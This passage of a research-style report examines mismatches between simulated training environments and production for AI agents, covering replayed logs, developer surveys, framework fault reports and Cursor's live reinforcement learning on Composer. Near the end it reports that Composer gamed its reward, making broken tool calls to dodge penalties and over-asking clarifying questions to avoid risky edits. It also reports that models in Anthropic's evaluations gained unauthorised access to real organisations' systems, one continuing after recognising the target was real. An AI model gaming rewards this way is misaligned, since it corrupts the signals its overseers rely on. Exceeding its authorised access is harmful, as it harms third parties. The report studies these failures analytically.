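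It then replays every recorded session in the copy and compares each step with the original. This catches errors that a check of the final result misses. In the shopping and delivery app Meituan, for example, the first tap on the button to disable quick payment only opens a confirmation. A copy built by a rival method switched the setting off at once, so an agent trained in it would never learn to confirm. That copy still passed its own test because the final setting was correct.

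To measure how much this checking helps, the researchers trained two agents from the same 9-billion-parameter model, each in a different set of app copies. They checked one set against the recordings, and the builder checked the other against its own understanding of the app. The researchers then tested both agents on the same 100 tasks in simulation and on real phones.

| Gain over the untrained model, points | In simulation | On real phones | Share retained |
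|---|---|---|---|
| Copies checked against recordings | 16.7 | 15.7 | 94.0% |
| Copies checked by their builder | 17.7 | 9.7 | 54.7% |

This is some of the best evidence so far on how much an inaccurate training environment hurts performance, because the tasks match across the two settings and the construction methods differ only in the check. In simulation, the two agents looked about the same, with the one trained on the less accurate copies slightly ahead. On the phones, that agent gained 6 points less than the other. The test excluded irreversible actions, so it doesn't measure the mistakes that would matter most in a shop.

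In Trace2World's copy of an app, buttons that no recording explains remain visible but do nothing. The copy therefore lacks actions that production has, and an agent may learn to ignore buttons that work in the real app. Only more recordings can fix this. Increasing the recordings for ten apps from 100 to 290 raised the number of supported routes from 270 to 512, with almost no loss of accuracy.

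### What logs leave out

A log reflects the choices of the agent that produced it. If the old refund agent never called `transfer_to_human`, its traces contain no reply from that tool and no record of what managers do with the cases they receive. Replaying these traces can show that a new agent tries to transfer a customer, but not whether the transfer would have helped.

Logs also reflect what users have learned to ask. If the agent can't handle partial refunds, customers may start to phone the shop instead, so these requests become rare in the logs. A new agent that handles them well would attract requests missing from the replays. Records from the telephone line, or from the period before the shop had an agent, can fill some of this gap, but they don't cover tasks that become possible only with the new agent.

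Choosing which traces to keep adds another bias. Shi and colleagues first matched their candidates to the overall mix of requests, then favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones. The second step makes the benchmark more informative, but an agent's score on the final 129 tasks no longer estimates its success rate with ordinary users.

Traces also go out of date. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better. They found that, for the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because of changes to the system prompt. In the system card for GPT-5.5, which also uses replayed conversations, OpenAI warns that both traffic and its internal processing drift over time. A shop's traces from last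 December would be a poor guide to March, but they might predict next December better than traces from November would.

Privacy limits which traces a developer can use. The main ChatGPT study covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The excluded sessions may well differ from the rest, since people have more reason to opt out when they discuss sensitive matters, and many demanding office tasks involve files. Shi and colleagues used traces only from users who had given explicit consent and don't publish the full collection, so other researchers can't check how well the 129 tasks represent it.

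Removing personal details can also remove the faults that made the traces valuable. If a privacy filter replaces every name with "Customer A", the misspelt names and near-duplicate accounts disappear, and the agent gets a new sign that the session isn't real. A better filter would replace "Katherine" and "Kathrine" with another name and a matching misspelling, and keep each replacement consistent across the session. A model trained on the traces can also memorise parts of them and repeat them to someone else. It is safer to extract the pattern of a fault, such as two accounts whose names differ by one letter, and rebuild it in the mock shop with an invented customer.

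## Evidence from deployed agents and from training on live traffic

Few companies publish their production traces, so most of what outsiders know about deployed agents comes from surveys and public fault reports. These describe real failures but rarely include details of the model's training. Training on live traffic comes closer to testing whether the simulation caused the failures, because it replaces simulated users with real ones.

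### What developers report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their best-known result is that 68 percent of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Only 86 respondents had an agent in production or a pilot, and 60 of them answered this question, so the margin of sampling error is about 12 percentage points either way.

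When asked for their top priority, 38 percent of respondents chose "core technical performance", 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent chose governance. The first category covers reliability, robustness and scalability, so the share most concerned with reliability alone may be smaller. Among the teams interviewed, seven had too few tests for their own tasks and relied on experts to check the agent's work. Five saw more errors as tasks became more complex, especially when they combined different kinds of data. Five had trouble connecting the agent to older systems with their own security and compliance rules. Some teams appear in more than one of these groups.

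A step limit reduces the harm from a mismatch, whatever its source. In the coupling example above, cutting the task from thirty steps to ten lowers the largest possible loss from 45 points to 18. If a person then corrects any error, the step count starts again from zero.

Many of the teams also make production more like a simulation. Some agents can only read data, and others work in a sandbox until automatic checks approve the result. One team hides the details of its production systems behind simplified tools. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. These measures probably prevent many failures, so the survey can't show how the same agents would perform without them. It also leaves out agents that never reached a pilot.

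Only one of the 20 teams, which built an agent for scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning for its application. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without further training, partly because teams found that they would have to repeat costly training whenever the underlying model changed. The developers of those models may well have used reinforcement learning in simulated environments, but not with each customer's tools and records. Some mismatch between training and deployment is therefore almost certain for these companies, although the survey doesn't measure its effects. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and agents built on current models may run for longer without help.

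### Three public fault reports

The fault reports that Zhou and colleagues collected for *AgentRobustBench* give more detail about individual failures. The team reread every report and replaced two that described other problems. They found no report that exactly matched four of their 22 perturbations.

One report concerns LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. Its `request_timeout` setting limits how long the software waits for a reply, but there is no limit by default, so the agent waits forever if no reply comes. Zhou and colleagues describe this as waiting for a slow tool, but the setting appears to govern calls to the language model. A reply in the forum thread *Agent stalling and LLM response not returning anything* traces a stalled agent to the same default in the component that contacts OpenAI's models. According to *Timeouts for agents*, part of LangChain's older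 JavaScript documentation, the software waits indefinitely for the model provider unless the developer sets a limit.

Training the model can't fix this fault, because the model never gets a turn to react. The time-out test in *AgentRobustBench* always returns an error message, so even an agent with a perfect score on it would hang here.

Time limits also need care. In *Graph randomly freezes without error*, a developer found that an agent kept failing because calls to OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro sometimes reached a ten-minute limit. The developer shortened the limit and added a retry. Some providers also send signals to keep a connection open during a long reply, and each signal resets the ordinary timer even if no text has arrived. LangChain therefore has a second timer that by default stops the call after 120 seconds without new content. Retrying a model call is fairly safe because, unlike retrying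 a refund, it changes nothing in the shop.

In a report mentioned earlier, OpenAI's software kit for building agents hung when two tool servers registered the same tool name. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference* explains that such collisions happen because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, has no formal guidance on keeping names distinct. Model providers reject requests that contain duplicate names, so each developer needs a workaround, such as prefixing each tool's name with its server's name.

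Adding a prefix to tool names can also cause a mismatch. If the agent trained with `refund_item`, its production prompt now lists `payments_refund_item` instead. An audit that checks the tool list before the harness adds the prefix would miss this change.

In the third report, from 2023, a user's misspelt word ended up in a tool name, so the model called a tool that didn't exist and the agent framework LlamaIndex crashed. The model should have chosen a name from its list, and the harness should have returned an error instead of crashing. The harness could also substitute the closest valid name, but this is risky in a shop that has both a `refund_item` and a `refund_items` tool.

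### Faults of the harness and faults of the model

One way to separate the two is to ask whether a better model in the same harness could have avoided the failure. The table applies this question to the three reports and two others from Zhou and colleagues' list.

| Fault | Could a better model have avoided it? | Repair outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| The software waits for a reply without limit | No | Set a time limit and retry |
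| Two servers register the same tool name | No | Reject or rename duplicates |
| A misspelt word becomes a tool name | Yes | Return an error with the valid names |
| A log-search tool gives "1h ago" as its default time, but its parser rejects that value | Only after the first rejection | Correct the description |
| A request to summarise a document goes to a search tool | Probably | Write clearer tool descriptions |

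A fault in the harness can still involve a train–deployment mismatch. If every call in the mock shop gets an immediate reply, a missing time limit does no harm, and nobody notices it until a real service is slow. Adding the time limit to the harness fixes the fault, but a simulation with some slow replies would have revealed it earlier.

Deployment platforms also restart, replace and shut down programs, and *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether these ordinary events violate the requirements of agents that otherwise run correctly. If the platform restarts the refund agent after the agent sends a refund but before the harness saves the conversation, the agent returns with no memory of the refund and may send it again. Neither the agent nor its developers get any practice with this in a mock shop where rollouts are never interrupted.

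Larger collections of faults suggest that problems outside the model are common. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and attributes the main reliability problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. But many of these users run the models on their own machines, so some of their failures are installation problems that don't affect companies renting access to a model.

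For *When Agents Fail* (2026), researchers read 4,341 posts and code samples about bugs in agents and classified 1,268 by type, cause, effect and the part of the agent involved. The reports come from developers who were still designing their agents, so many of the bugs may never have reached a customer.

Where researchers look for faults also affects which ones they find. People post on a framework's public page when they think its maintainers can fix something, so crashes and wrong defaults are over-represented there, whereas a customer who receives the wrong refund complains to the shop. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures in the research literature with those in GitHub records and sorts them by who or what was responsible. It warns that differences between the two sources reflect which failures each makes visible and may not match how often those failures occur.

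Failures that raise no alarm are especially likely to be missing from simulated environments. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies these silent failures in one production agent system, using 22 published incident reports. The system now has 827 automated checks, which gives an idea of the work needed to find such failures. The paper's author credits Claude with help on the incident reports and the paper. Because the study covers only one system, it can't show how common silent failures are elsewhere.

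### When a model takes live systems for simulated ones

Faults in the harness and the model can also combine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs Anthropic reviewed. The Claude Mythos 5 incident described earlier was one of the three incidents.

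In all three, the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. According to the company, the models therefore treated live systems as part of the exercise. These models were being evaluated, not deployed, but the refund agent could make a similar mistake if someone connected a test shop to the real payment service.

Anthropic, which is judging its own product, considers the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. The false prompt and the open connection explain how the models reached live systems, but they don't fully explain why Claude Opus 4.7 continued after eventually recognising, in all four of its runs, that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, although it had already gained access. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

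### The missing link to training

Like the perturbation tests, public reports can't show whether clean training caused a failure, because they rarely name the environment in which the model learned to use tools. A deployed agent may also have failed because its harness left out a detail the model needed.

Researchers often fill this gap by inference. Mehta and colleagues, for example, cite the survey's findings on the ten-step limit and reliability concerns, and hypothesize that simplified training environments are partly responsible. This is reasonable, but companies might limit an agent to ten steps for other reasons, such as cost, regulation or the lack of a good way to check its work.

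Testing the hypothesis would require training two agents the same way, one in a clean environment and one in an environment modelled on production, then randomly assigning customers to them in the same harness. Neither the survey nor the fault reports include such a comparison.

### How Cursor trains Composer on live traffic

Cursor, which makes the code editor described above, uses its customers' sessions to train its Composer models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains why and how.

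Cursor already works to make its simulated environments faithful, and it trained Composer 2 in the same harness that the released model uses. But Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a user's computer than the user. A model that plays the user introduces errors, as the comparisons between simulated and human customers also showed. Live training avoids these errors by repeatedly training the model on real users' reactions.

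1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to users whose editor is set to Auto, a mode in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Software in the editor records how users react to the model's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards.
3. The training software uses the rewards to calculate a change to all of the model's weights.
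4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, a private benchmark based on its own engineers' coding sessions, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day. This speed keeps the data nearly *on-policy*, meaning produced by the same model that is being trained. After many updates, old sessions contain actions that the current model might no longer take. According to Jackson and colleagues, learning from them would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

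Like a log, a live session normally contains only one attempt at each request, whereas GRPO needs several. A user may reject an edit because the model made a mistake, because the request was unusually hard, or because the user changed plans. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and need large batches to make progress.

Few companies have enough traffic for this. Suppose users keep 70 percent of a model's edits and an update raises the rate to 71.6 percent. A standard statistical test would need about 13,000 edits from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. A shop with 200 refund requests a day would need more than four months to detect a similar improvement in its refund agent.

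### What the results show

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and they come from real users doing their own work, which is rare in this field. But the figures are Cursor's own, and it published them without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. It also doesn't specify whether the changes are percentages of the starting rates or percentage points.

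The test also doesn't show that removing the mismatch caused the gains. Live training gave the model additional updates, and the same number of updates in a simulator might have helped too. The rewards come from users' reactions, much like two of the three measures, so some improvement on those two would be expected. To isolate the effect of live users, Cursor would have to continue training a second copy in simulation for as long, with rewards as similar as possible, and include it in the A/B test.

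### Two ways Composer exploited its rewards

Training Composer exposed two flaws in the way Cursor calculated rewards. The first was that Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, such as malformed ones, from the training data. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward.

Discarding data can teach a model to make broken calls. Suppose the model succeeds at a difficult request 20 percent of the time, and earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call is discarded, so it produces no reward. Training makes genuine attempts at such requests less likely and doesn't directly change the probability of broken calls. Since the probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more common.

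Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as negative examples. A developer who copies this fix should distinguish calls the agent got wrong from valid calls that failed because a service was down. Penalizing both would repeat the problem with the timed-out kettle refund.

The second flaw was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more questions instead of editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

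This exploit also makes the A/B result harder to interpret. If a model avoids the riskiest edits, users will keep a larger share of the rest, even if the model gets less done. Cursor doesn't report whether it ran the test before or after the correction, or how the number of edits changed during the test. A count of completed tasks alongside the share of edits kept would help to rule out this explanation.

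Both flaws were in the reward, and perfectly realistic users and tools did not prevent them. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely in live training but less likely to succeed, because real users notice when a model isn't helping. That safeguard works only for problems that users can see and that affect the reward. A customer who gives up on an agent sends no dissatisfied follow-up, and a user may keep an edit for months before discovering that it contains a security flaw.

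### Risks to users and slow feedback

Cursor's tests before each release can catch a general decline, but they are likely to miss rare harms. Suppose an update causes the model to delete an important file in one session out of 10,000. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of showing no such deletion. If the checkpoint then serves a million sessions before Cursor replaces it, about 100 users lose a file.

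A developer can reduce this risk by giving each checkpoint to a small share of users first and keeping the previous version ready. Coding suits this approach fairly well, since programmers can review an edit and usually undo it. In a shop, restoring the earlier checkpoint doesn't recover money the agent has already sent. The refund agent would still need its approval limits during live training, and should first practise irreversible actions in simulation.

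A new model can also break prompts and procedures that depended on the old one's behaviour, and some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running for this reason. Releasing several new versions a day would make such problems harder to trace, unless the developer records which checkpoint handled each session.

Live training also depends on quick feedback. Most interactions with Composer are short, and Cursor usually learns within an hour how a user reacted. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result, and they are adapting the method to such tasks. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge finished work instead of a single edit.

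If Cursor replaces its checkpoint every five hours, a user's reaction to a ten-hour task arrives when a newer checkpoint is already in use. The data are no longer on-policy if the training software waits for that reaction, but without waiting, the model learns mainly from short tasks. A single judgement on hundreds of steps also gives little information about which step was wrong.

Some deployed agents wait much longer for feedback. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose mistakes are noticed only when they cause financial losses or delay the approval of patients' treatment. For the refund agent, the first sign of a duplicate payment might be a discrepancy in the accounts at the end of the month. By then, a developer on Cursor's schedule would have released more than a hundred newer versions.
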